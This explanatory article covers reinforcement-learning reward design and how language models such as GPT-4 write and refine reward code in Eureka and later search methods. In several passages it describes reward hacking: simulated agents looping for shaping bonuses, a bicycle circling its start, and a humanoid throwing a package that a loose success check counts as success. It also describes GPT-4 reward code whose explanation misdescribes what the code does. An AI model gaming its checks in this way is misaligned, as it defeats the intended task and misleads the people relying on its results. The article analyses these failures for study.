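# Reward functions and exploration goals written by language models

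## Why rewards are hard to write and sparse ones hard to learn from

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a behaviour by trial and error, using a number called the reward that it receives after each action. For most of the field's history, people wrote the rule that produces this number by hand. Since 2023, researchers have been giving parts of this job to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the reward as Python code, and other groups have had a model suggest what to try next or judge how well things are going. They were responding to two older difficulties. A reward given only for finishing a task is easy to write, but programs often can't learn from it. Rewarding progress makes learning much easier, but it is very easy to write that kind of reward incorrectly.

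### Agent, reward and return

One example is a small grid of rooms where one room holds a key, a locked door closes off another, and the goal is a square behind the door. The learner, or agent, acts one step at a time. The state is everything that affects what happens next: the agent's square, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. The agent's actions are to move, to pick up or drop the key, and to unlock the door. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent picks an action in each state. After every step, the reward function takes the old state, the action and the new state, and returns a number r.

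Training does not aim at the next reward. It aims at the sum of all of them, the return, in which later rewards normally count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return, so finishing sooner gives a higher return. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, and the agent has no other information about what the task is.

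For the key-door-goal task, the obvious reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. This reward is unambiguous, but it is sparse, meaning that it is nonzero only at rare events. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, so it has to reach the goal by accident before it can learn anything from the reward.

Suppose that in one episode (one attempt, of limited length) a random agent has a 1 in 20 chance of picking up the key. Once it has the key, it has a 1 in 20 chance of unlocking the door, and once the door is open, a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the goal. The chance of completing all three stages is then 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 8,000. The first reward takes 8,000 episodes on average, and about 37% of training runs will still have had no reward after that many. Until the first reward, every policy the agent has tried has a return of zero, so the agent has no basis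 for preferring one to another. With two more stages of the same difficulty, the average wait rises to 3.2 million episodes.

Assuming that the stages are independent probably overestimates the chance of success. In an episode of fixed length, steps spent looking for the key leave fewer for finding the door, so the later stages are less likely to succeed. A layout with the key right beside the door would have the opposite effect. In either case, the wait for a reward grows roughly exponentially with the number of stages.

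If the agent is also rewarded for getting the key, it receives its first reward after about 20 episodes. Once it fetches the key reliably, it needs about 20 more to unlock the door by chance and, if that is rewarded too, another 20 to find the goal. Even with the training time in between, this is a much easier problem than learning from a reward for the goal alone.

### Shaping, and how it goes wrong

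Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide learning towards a sparse one. A naive version here gives a bonus of 1 for picking up the key, but the agent can drop the key and pick it up again. In an endless episode at γ = 0.99, a policy that repeats this forever has a return of about 50, while one that takes the key once, opens the door and reaches the goal gets less than 2.

Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account and reduces it to a toy problem. Each step gives a reward of −1, a step in the right direction adds 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. One step forward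 and one step back then gives a total of 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this enough times collects more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

This is a classic case of reward hacking, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines as behaviour that maximises the proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. The proxy is whatever stands in for what people want. DeepMind (2020), which calls the problem specification gaming, attributed it to the task specification and not to the learning algorithm. The bicycle example fits this explanation, because the algorithm succeeded at earning a reward that didn't match what its designers wanted.

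### Potential-based shaping

The loop disappears if the designer charges for going backwards exactly what going forwards pays. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. Then add to the reward for each step from s to s′ the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

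To see what this does to the return, add up the discounted bonuses along a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … that ends in s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂), the third removes it, and so on down the line. The sum telescopes, and only the two ends survive:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

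The first of these terms vanishes if the designer sets the potential of terminal states to zero. It also vanishes if the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the state where the agent starts. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same constant, and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

In the key-door-goal grid, let the potential Φ be −3 at the start, −2 with the key in hand, −1 with the door open and 0 at the goal. Ignoring discounting, reaching each stage now adds 1 to the reward, and dropping the key subtracts 1. With γ = 0.99, even an agent that never leaves its first square collects 0.99 × (−3) + 3 = 0.03 at every step, which adds up to 0.03/0.01 = 3 over an endless episode. An agent that finishes the task also collects 3 in discounted bonuses. Their returns therefore differ only by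 the original reward for the goal, as guaranteed for potential-based shaping.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts potential-based shaping, which rewards improvement in Φ, with direct shaping, which adds the current value of Φ to the reward at every step. A bonus for every step the agent holds the key gives it a reason to stand still with the key. Language models writing reward code have made this kind of mistake too.

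As a partial converse, Ng and colleagues also proved that, among bonuses added to the reward, only potential-based ones preserve the best policies in general. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the original result, that potential-based bonuses preserve the best policies, to Porteus in 1975. They also note that the converse relies on an assumption about the environment's transitions that later work weakened.

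The guarantee covers only the best policy for the original reward, so if that reward was wrong, shaping preserves the wrong optimum. It also doesn't ensure faster learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that whether shaping speeds up learning depends on the task's own rewards and on the agent's initial Q-values, which are its starting estimates of the return from each action. They derived a simple shift of the potential that can improve learning without changing the preferences the potential encodes. In the grid above, adding a constant to Φ changes the 0.03 rewards for idling, which are among the first rewards an untrained agent receives.

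Someone still has to choose Φ. The ideal choice is the optimal value function, the return that the best policy would get from each state, but finding it amounts to solving the original problem. Klassen's slides give rougher estimates. For a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For a grid where the agent must collect four flags in order and then reach the goal, it is −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t, where n is the number of subgoals already done and t is the estimated number of steps to the goal. Both formulas use knowledge of the task that the agent does not have when it starts.

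### Paying for novelty

A designer without such knowledge can pay the agent for encountering anything new. This is an intrinsic reward, a reward for exploring or learning that is separate from the reward for the task. A well-known example is random network distillation (RND), a method from 2018. It uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second trains on the observations the agent actually meets, and learns to reproduce the first one's output. The intrinsic reward is the squared error between them:

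r_int = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²,

where f is the fixed network and f̂ the trained one. On familiar observations the second network has had practice and the error is small. The first time the agent holds the key, the observation is unlike earlier ones, the error jumps, and so does the reward. As the key becomes routine the bonus fades, and the agent has more to gain from the door.

Rewarding novelty creates its own difficulty, known as the noisy-TV problem. If one of the rooms contains a television showing random static, an agent whose intrinsic reward is its error in predicting the next observation can never learn to predict the static, so it keeps earning reward and stays in front of the screen. RND is less exposed because its second network predicts a fixed function of what the agent is already looking at, rather than what comes next. It can eventually learn the images on a television with a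 dozen channels. A screen that keeps producing new images is harder, because each one is novel and so earns reward.

Schmidhuber's formal theory of curiosity, which goes back to 1990, rewards an agent for improving its predictions. The agent earns reward for finding a pattern that is "previously unknown but learnable", and none for watching static, which nobody can learn to predict. In principle, this keeps the agent from fixating on the television. But if a key and the wallpaper are both new and learnable, the reward does not tell the agent that the key matters more. People already have that kind of knowledge when they enter the room. It is an exploration prior, meaning knowledge of which behaviours are worth trying that is held before any experience, and text written by people contains a great deal of it.

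### The reward design problem

Shaping and novelty bonuses both separate what the agent is paid for from what the designer wants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the separation explicit, and Ma and colleagues adapted a 2010 version of their framework for Eureka. A reward design problem has four parts:

- a world model M, with the states, the actions and the rules by which actions change states;
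- a space of reward functions from which to choose;
- a learning algorithm A, which takes a reward function R and returns a trained policy, A_M(R);
- a fitness function F, which scores the trained policy on the real task.

The problem is to find the R that maximizes F(A_M(R)), and R does not have to resemble F. In the key-door-goal task, F could be the share of episodes that end at the goal.

Singh and colleagues showed that the reward an agent learns best from can differ greatly from the measure used to judge it. Their agent lives in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Rewarding the agent only for being fed did very poorly. The best reward function subtracted 0.05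 for each step on which the agent was hungry and thirsty and only 0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, and every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but scored worse, because they rewarded not being thirsty too much.

The whole scheme depends on F. For a game or a simulated robot hand, somebody can usually define success. Elsewhere, defining it may be the hardest part. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that even a finished reward function is hard to check against its human stakeholder's preferences.

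### How people actually do it

The best evidence on how practitioners write rewards is a survey in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). Of 24 respondents who had designed a reward function within the past year, 22 (92%) had refined it by trial and error. Ma and colleagues cite the survey as finding that 89% of respondents judged their rewards suboptimal, but that figure does not appear in the paper or its appendix. The closest survey question was whether respondents had seen suboptimal behaviour after training. Four answered no, so at most 20 of 24 (83%) had seen any. Seven reported an agent exploiting a loophole in the reward. Suboptimal behaviour does not necessarily mean the reward is bad, and 11 respondents had dealt with a plateau by changing the algorithm or its settings.

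Booth and colleagues then returned to the hungry-thirsty grid, in episodes of 200 steps, to test whether a reward that works for one learner works for another, and found that it mostly doesn't. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a simple learning algorithm did with each, changed the discount factor or the learning rate, and ranked them again. The correlation between rankings, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, was between 0.04 and 0.12. Across four different algorithms, with 107 reward functions that people had written, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward function gave an average score of 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with another, A2C. Thirty further runs narrowed the gap to roughly 139,000 against 15,000. In the terms of the reward design problem, the best R depends on A, and Booth and colleagues describe a reward tuned to one learner's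 quirks as overfit.

They also watched 30 people design rewards for an hour each. The paper calls them experts, though most were PhD students and seven were undergraduates. Participants were given the grid and could choose the algorithm and write any reward they liked. Of the 30, 25 submitted a reward that was correct when food and water lay in adjacent corners, but only 14 submitted one that was still correct when the corners were opposite, so 53% had failed to encode the task. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid for adjacent corners, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that a reward they had tried and rejected did much better with at least one standard algorithm. This test is loose, and a stricter one that averages over three algorithms gives 11 of 24 (46%).

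The transcripts suggest why so many participants went wrong. Most (83%) rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards, and only 30% showed signs of considering how rewards add up. One participant reasoned, plausibly, that being fed and not thirsty is best, being hungry and thirsty is worst, and being not thirsty is better than being not hungry. The resulting reward gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under it was to stand at the water and drink until the episode ended. Nearly everyone (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could have learned from the sparse one.

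These findings all come from a single small grid with a known measure of success, and larger tasks could give different results. Booth and colleagues advise writing the reward function twice, first to state the problem and then as a setting of the learning algorithm, to be tuned like any other.

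## How Eureka and its predecessors write reward code

In trial-and-error reward design, a language model can write the initial reward function and, after someone trains a policy on it, use the results to improve the function. The systems just before Eureka mainly automated the first step.

### Templates and free-form code

Language to Rewards (L2R), which Yu and colleagues published in 2023, uses two prompts. With the first, a language model turns an instruction into a description of the desired motion by filling in a template. With the second, a model converts that description into calls to a small library of human-written reward functions. Ma and colleagues rebuilt L2R as a baseline for Eureka. In one of their examples, the task is to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible, and the resulting reward sets targets of 1.1 for torso height, 3.6 for speed and 0 for heading. Each term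 is minus the absolute difference between the actual value and the target, so the height term is −|h − 1.1|, and the reward is the sum of the three terms. This reward penalises running faster than 3.6 because the library had no function for maximising speed, and the model could only choose a target number.

Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, also dates from 2023 but doesn't use the library. According to *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a compact representation of the environment and writes a complete reward program, which it can revise in response to human comments. Free-form code can express anything the simulator's variables allow, but a person still has to watch the trained policy and comment on it.

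### Eureka's loop

Eureka replaces that person with a fitness function F, the measure of task success from the reward design problem. It also needs a description of the task and the simulator's source code. The search then goes as follows.

1. A script extracts the part of the source code that computes the agent's observations, leaving out any existing reward. For the humanoid, this gives GPT-4 the names of variables such as the torso's position and velocity, and the formulas behind them. The prompt also contains the task description and some general advice on writing reward code.
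2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Some of them crash, but sampling many makes a total failure unlikely: if only one in five ran, all 16 would fail about 3% of the time (0.8¹⁶). In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a policy on each reward function that runs.
4. F scores the trained policies, and the reward function with the highest score becomes the starting point for the next round.
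5. A program compiles a report on how training with that reward went. GPT-4 receives the report and the code, and writes 16 new versions.

The search runs for five rounds and keeps the best reward from any of them. The prompt contains only the latest winner and its report, so GPT-4 has no record of earlier attempts. Ma and colleagues run the whole search from scratch five times for each task.

Eureka calls the report in the last step reward reflection. Every reward function must return its components separately as well as their total, so the program can list each component's value at ten points during training, along with the success measure and episode length. The prompt advises GPT-4 to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, to rescale, rewrite or drop a component that barely changes, and to rescale one that is much larger than the others. In one humanoid run, a term for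 upright posture stayed at about 3.3 throughout training while the speed term climbed from 1 to over 200. GPT-4 rescaled both and added a penalty for energetic actions, and fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

These reports can also be misleading. In another example, a simulated hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, and the rotation reward stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 for almost all of training. Following the prompt's advice would have meant changing that component. But consecutive successes rose from under 1 to almost 9 over the same period, probably because the simulator sets a new target after each success. A skilled hand is therefore always starting another rotation, and the object's average distance from the target hardly changes. GPT-4 left the component alone, which was probably right.

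The search needs many training runs. One search has 5 × 16 = 80 candidates, and five searches have 400. Training on the final reward with five random seeds brings the total to 405 runs per task, or 11,745 for the paper's 29 tasks, minus any that crashed. This is practical because the simulator, Isaac Gym, runs on graphics processors and can make policy learning up to a thousand times faster. A single search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 processors.

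### One reward, line by line

Ma and colleagues show an example reward function for the object-turning task, marked with edits GPT-4 made during the search. The function takes as inputs the object's position, orientation and angular velocity, the target orientation, and the fingertip positions.

The first lines measure how far the object is from its target orientation. The simulator stores an orientation as a unit quaternion, four numbers whose squares add up to 1. The code multiplies the object's four numbers by the target's and adds the products. The sum, d, equals 1 when the two quaternions are identical. The rotation reward is

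exp(−30 × |d − 1|/2).

For an object that is θ degrees off target, d is normally cos(θ/2), so the reward is 1 at 0°, 0.60 at 30° and 0.01 at 90°. GPT-4 had raised the constant from 20 to 30. With 20, the rewards at 30° and 90° would have been 0.71 and 0.05, so the edit concentrates the reward closer to the target.

This formula can give a perfectly aligned object almost no reward. A quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, so d can be −1 when the object is aligned, which makes the reward exp(−30). Ma and colleagues modelled the orientation function in their version of L2R on the human reward. It avoids this problem by using the angle between the two orientations, which is the same for either sign. The flaw's effect depends on how often the simulator produces the opposite sign, which can't be determined from the reward code.

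The next lines compute m, the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip. In the earlier version, as printed, the distance reward was m, so keeping the fingers away from the object would increase the reward. The edited version uses exp(−10m), which is 1 at zero distance and 0.37 at 10 centimetres. Another line restricts the result to between 0 and 1, which has no effect because it is already in that range.

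The last component is an "angular velocity penalty", meant to discourage the object from spinning too fast. It is zero up to a speed of 0.5. Above that, the code computes exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), and the total reward is

0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × penalty.

| Angular speed | Penalty | Amount deducted from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.607 | 0.121 |
| 1.0 | 0.082 | 0.016 |
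| 1.5 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The penalty is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster. An agent can avoid nearly all of it by increasing the object's spin from 0.6 to 1.5. Subtracting the exponential from 1 would have given a penalty that grows with speed, which is what the name suggests.

This is unlikely to be a printing error, because the paper's appendix reproduces an unedited GPT-4 answer with the same mistake. There the threshold is 5 and the constant is 10, so the penalty falls from 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 to about 0.00005 at 6. GPT-4 describes the term as a penalty for large angular velocities. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 when the term was added. Each score comes from a single training run, and the second is the best of up to 16 candidates, so the increase could be luck. The object may also have rarely turned at speeds where the penalty mattered,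 or a penalty concentrated just above one speed may have happened to help.

Because the reward is readable code, anyone with a calculator can find this error, whereas a similar error in a reward computed by a neural network would be very hard to spot. But a reader has to work through the formulas, since the variable names and GPT-4's explanation both describe a term that the code doesn't contain. Even a careful reading doesn't show which states the trained policy will visit, so it can't establish whether a mistake is harmless.

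### What Eureka achieved

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks came from Isaac Gym, and their robots include walking robots, a quadcopter and an arm that opens a cabinet. The other 20, from a benchmark called Dexterity, require two robot hands to do things like unscrew a bottle cap or stack blocks. They compared Eureka's reward functions with the ones that come with the benchmarks, which were written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

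According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed these human rewards on 83% of the tasks. In the results section, it matches or exceeds them on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the abstract's figure seems to include ties.

The abstract also reports an average normalised improvement of 52%. For each task, the normalised score is

(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|,

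where each term is the fitness that a policy reaches when it trains on that reward, and "Sparse" means training directly on F. The human reward scores 1 by definition. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few were enormous. On the cabinet task, one Eureka reward scored 11.98. The cabinet scores are so large because the human reward there was hardly better than the sparse one. In a later re-run by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, training on the sparse reward opened the cabinet 4% of the time and training on the human reward 11%, so every seven percentage points count as a whole unit.

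L2R did about as well as the human rewards on simple tasks like balancing a pole, and much worse on complex ones. Its library helped it by including pieces of the human rewards, but an error in the Dexterity prompt was a handicap. The description of the function that rewards moving two objects apart ends by saying that this brings them closer together.

When reward reflection was removed and GPT-4 received only fitness scores, Eureka's average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex tasks. Eureka also performed worse with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, but still reached the human level on most Isaac tasks.

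Eureka's best-known demonstration is a simulated hand spinning a pen, which took two stages of training. Ma and colleagues first trained a policy to turn the pen to random orientations, using a reward Eureka had written for that task. They then continued training with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen many times in a row, while policies trained on only one of the two stages couldn't complete a single spin.

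Ma and colleagues also tested whether Eureka was just rediscovering the human rewards. They computed the human and Eureka rewards for the states and actions from training runs and measured the correlation between them. The correlation was mostly weak and tended to be lower on harder tasks. In a few cases it was negative even though Eureka's reward worked better. They suggest that Eureka can find design principles that go against human intuition.

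A low correlation is weak evidence for that. A potential-based bonus, for example, can lower a reward's correlation with the original without changing the best policy. One of the negatively correlated examples, another reward for turning an object, also has a simpler explanation. Its correlation is −0.26, and its score is 45% above the human reward's. Its rotation term is exp(−0.5 × min(d, 1 − d)), with d as before. This equals 1 both when the object is aligned and d = 1 and when it is half a turn away and d = 0. It is highest, at 1.65, when the object is aligned and d = −1. A comment in the code gives the range of the minimum as 0 to 1, which is wrong when d is negative. The policy may have learned to reach the target by way of d = −1. If so, the reward worked because of a mistake about the sign of d and doesn't reveal a new principle.

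### How far "human-level" holds

The paper's title calls this human-level reward design. The experiment compares one human-written reward per task with the best of up to 400 candidates from GPT-4. Nobody recorded how many versions the human designers tried, but they are very unlikely to have trained 400 policies for each task. The experiment supports the claim that GPT-4, given many training runs, can match the reward an expert wrote for a benchmark. It doesn't compare GPT-4 with an expert who has the same number of runs.

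Eureka also selects rewards by F, the metric Ma and colleagues use to report its results. Retraining with the final reward five times removes much of the luck in picking the highest of many noisy scores, but Eureka still has the advantage of having optimized for the metric used to judge it. A human designer may also have cared about smooth or safe movement, which F doesn't measure. When Ma and colleagues had people describe in words what they wanted from the running humanoid, most viewers preferred the resulting gait, although it was slower.

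A smaller issue with the scoring is that the reported result for each training run is the highest of ten measurements taken along the way. Every method is scored this way, but it favours those whose performance fluctuates, and Eureka's training curves were less smooth than those of the human-written rewards.

The settings of the learning algorithm, however, favoured the human-written rewards. Ma and colleagues used each benchmark's own PPO settings, which its developers had tuned to suit those rewards. This could be a considerable handicap for Eureka, because Booth and colleagues found that the ranking of rewards depends strongly on the learner.

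Some of the human rewards were also poor. In one Dexterity task, one hand holds a kettle and the other a bucket, and they must bring the spout close to the bucket. The human reward gives a bonus for this only when the distances from the five fingers to the handle total less than 0.7 for each hand. During training the left hand's total averaged around 0.85, so the bonus seldom applied, and the final success rate was 11%. Starting from this reward, Eureka reached 91% after one round. On every task where Ma and colleagues started Eureka from a human reward, the result beat both that reward and Eureka started without one. They conclude that people tend to know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

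Other groups have since run Eureka as a baseline, with mixed results. Yang and colleagues, using the model DeepSeek-V3, got an average success rate of 46.6% on the 20 Dexterity tasks with Eureka's rewards, against 45.9% with the human rewards. On seven Isaac tasks, Gao and colleagues got an average normalised score of 0.63 with the small model GPT-4o-mini and 2.00 with GPT-4o. In *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a robot moving through a crowd reached its goal 86.7% of the time with Eureka's reward and 89.4% with a hand-written one. All three groups were presenting a rival method and had little reason to get the most out of Eureka. Still, whether Eureka matches a human reward seems to depend on the task, the model and the quality of the human reward.

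### Evolution or more samples

Ma and colleagues call their evolutionary search "indispensable" based on a test in which two rounds of 16 rewards gave better results on both benchmarks than 32 rewards sampled independently. The second round built on the best of the first. A full search has 80 candidates, but they did not compare it with 80 independent samples.

Recent work on similar searches gives some reason for doubt. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) analysed 600 runs in which a language model repeatedly improved a program. Researchers usually compare methods by the number of programs they try, but Oved and colleagues counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Each program from an evolutionary search took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt includes earlier programs, while an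 independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000. With the same number of tokens, evolution was at most 5% better than independent sampling in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the same geometry problem, it was 23 to 28% better.

Three of the five tasks were about computer systems, such as scheduling transactions, and two were geometry problems. None was reward design. This matters because generating tokens probably accounts for little of the compute used in reward design. Zhao and colleagues point out that in most searches of this kind a candidate program takes little compute to evaluate, while each candidate reward requires training a policy. The number of candidates is therefore a better measure of compute than the number of tokens, and Ma and colleagues used it.

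But even by that measure, evolution was at most 5% better in 11 of Oved and colleagues' 15 combinations. The results also vary with the model. The main experiments used GPT-5 mini, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average lead on the three systems tasks was 30% at equal tokens. The budgets somewhat favoured independent sampling, which had levelled off by the end while evolution was still improving. It is therefore unclear how much Eureka gains from its later rounds, and drawing 80 independent samples per task would be a simple way to find out.

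Re-runs of Eureka suggest that the gains may be modest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *MLREF* that, on average, Eureka improved early and then levelled off. On a task where two hands pass an object, its best candidate was much worse in later rounds than in the first. Yang and colleagues saw performance drop during the search on 23% of Isaac tasks. In three quarters of those cases, the model had changed only the numbers in the reward, not its components. On one task it kept switching between the same few settings.

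### Later search methods

Yang and colleagues' method, URDP, therefore has the language model propose reward components but uses a different algorithm to set their weights. URDP gives each component an uncertainty score, which is 1 minus the share of samples that contain a nearly identical component. It discards duplicate candidate reward functions before any training. It then sets the weights in the remaining candidates by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of earlier trials and uses it to choose the most promising weights to try next. Candidates with unusual components get more of these trials.

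URDP needed 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka to reach its best reward, though the figure was 72% on Dexterity and 33% on the ManiSkill2 benchmark. With equal numbers of runs, its average success rate on Dexterity was 67.5%, against Eureka's 46.6%. On the Isaac tasks, its normalised score was 3.42 against 1.61, a gain of 113%, although the text of the paper gives 132%. When Yang and colleagues had the language model tune the weights instead, the results were worse, which supports their diagnosis.

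RF-Agent, by Gao and colleagues, addresses Eureka's lack of memory. It keeps all the rewards it has tried in a tree, where each reward is a revision of the one above it. To decide which to revise next, it goes down the tree, at each level choosing the branch with the highest value of

Q + λ × (√(2 ln(N_parent + 1)/N) + v).

Q is a normalised score based on the reward and its best descendants. N counts visits to this branch and N_parent counts visits to its parent, so the square root favours branches the search has visited less often. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. The weight λ shrinks over time, which shifts the search from exploring to refining. The model then revises the chosen reward in one of five ways, for instance by changing its structure, borrowing from another successful reward or trying something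 deliberately different.

With 80 candidates each, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 on the seven Isaac tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 2.68 with GPT-4o, while Eureka averaged 0.63 and 2.00. Gao and colleagues also ran ten Dexterity tasks with GPT-4o-mini and up to 512 candidates. On three of them, including unscrewing a bottle cap and putting an object in a bucket, Eureka's success rate was less than half that of the human reward, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the human reward.

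Those results did not carry over when Liu and colleagues ran both methods with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Eureka's success rate was 99% on the bottle cap task, about the same as RF-Agent's, and 71% on the bucket task, compared with 18% for RF-Agent.

Liu and colleagues' method, MLREF, treats a reward as a weighted sum of modules and keeps a pool of modules from one round to the next. In each round the language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules. The weights combine the model's judgement with a measure of how closely each module's reward tracked performance during training. If every new version of the pool does clearly worse than the best so far, MLREF goes back to the previous version.

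Liu and colleagues report that this beats the best baseline by 25.2% on seven Isaac tasks, but the whole lead comes from the cabinet. They did not limit the scores as Ma and colleagues had done, so the cabinet counts for 13.7 in MLREF's average. Recalculating the averages without that task changes the order:

| Average normalised score | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues (GPT-4o), all seven tasks | 2.00 | 2.68 | – |
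| The same, without the cabinet | 1.19 | 1.34 | – |
| Liu and colleagues (DeepSeek-V4-Flash), all seven tasks | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| The same, without the cabinet | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.56 |

On six of the seven tasks combined, the oldest and simplest method did best in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Capping the cabinet's score at 3 gives the same order. MLREF did improve on the cabinet task, opening the cabinet 99.7% of the time, compared with 39.7% for Eureka. On ten Dexterity tasks, MLREF had the highest average success rate, 70.8% against Eureka's 66.4%, but it came first on only two and Eureka on five. Many of these rates varied widely between training runs, so small differences in the averages don't mean much.

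The choice of language model may matter more than the search method. Liu and colleagues removed parts of MLREF one at a time on three tasks. MLREF kept 73% of its performance without the pool and 53% without reflection, but only 41% when GPT-4o replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The reduced versions often chose rewards that had scored well during the search but did worse in the final test. Any method that picks the highest of many noisy scores runs this risk.

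EvoNav, by Zhao and colleagues, tries to reduce the amount of training needed to find a good reward. It first uses simple rules to rank recorded robot trajectories by success, progress and collisions. A candidate reward scores well if it ranks the trajectories in a similar order, which can be checked without any training. After ten generations, the eight surviving candidates go through 16 rounds of short training, 8,000 steps each, and the language model revises them after every round. Each candidate then gets a full training run of ten million steps in each of three rounds. That makes 24 full training runs, compared with 80 in a single Eureka search.

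The robot reached its goal 93.2% of the time with the final EvoNav reward, compared with 89.4% for the hand-written one, and collided with people in 4.5% of episodes instead of 7.9%. Most of the gain in success rate came from the stages that needed little compute, since the rate was already 92.9% before full training. But the robot also spent 7.7% of its time in places where people were about to walk, compared with 4.2% with the hand-written reward. The rules used to rank trajectories in the first stage did not include this measure.

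## How a written reward is judged when no success measure exists

Eureka can compare 80 reward functions without anyone watching because people wrote a fitness function for each task. Ma and colleagues list these functions for all 29 of their tasks, and each is usually a single line of code. The one for the pole on a cart measures how long the pole stays up, the one for the cabinet checks whether the door has opened past a set point, and the one for the humanoid measures the distance gained at each step.

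Functions this short leave out parts of the task. In the kettle task, the hands are supposed to pour water into the bucket, but the fitness function only checks that the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, so a policy can succeed without tipping the kettle. A fitness function can also contradict the task. Two door tasks are both described as closing an open door. As printed, success means that door_handle_dist is above 0.5 in one task and below 0.5 in the other. Unless the name means different things in the two tasks, one of these functions rewards the opposite of the task described.

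A fitness function can be sparse because it only has to rank finished policies, and in that respect it is easier to write than a reward. But it still has to identify the right behaviour, and Ma and colleagues accept that Eureka needs tasks where that behaviour is easy to define. They give running in a stable gait as an example of a harder task.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, in which a humanoid was supposed to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package, and the benchmark's success check counted this as a success. To rule out throwing, the check would have to measure where the humanoid stands, whether it keeps contact and how smoothly it pushes. A designer would need the same quantities to write the reward by hand.

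### Comments from people

When a task has no success measure, Ma and colleagues have a person watch the policy and say what is wrong with it. GPT-4 writes one reward per round instead of 16, and the person's comment replaces the automatic report on training.

They tried this on the running humanoid. The first reward function mainly rewarded forward speed, and the humanoid moved in what looked like squat jumps. A person asked for something more like running, so GPT-4 added a bonus for alternating the legs. The next policy waddled like a duck with its torso low, and the one after that hopped on one foot. GPT-4's fourth reward function discouraged hopping but dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person asked GPT-4 to restore it. Anyone watching the videos could have made the first three comments, but the last one required reading GPT-4's answer.

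Watching videos also doesn't reveal whether the code measures what it is supposed to. GPT-4 added a penalty for having both feet off the ground, calculated from entries 54 and 55 of the observations. According to the observation code in the paper's appendix, those entries are the forces in the first two joints, and the force sensors don't start until entry 75. The bonus for alternating legs uses the positions of the same two joints. In another version of the humanoid, built for the MuJoCo simulator, both are in the abdomen. The gait improved anyway, perhaps because of the posture terms.

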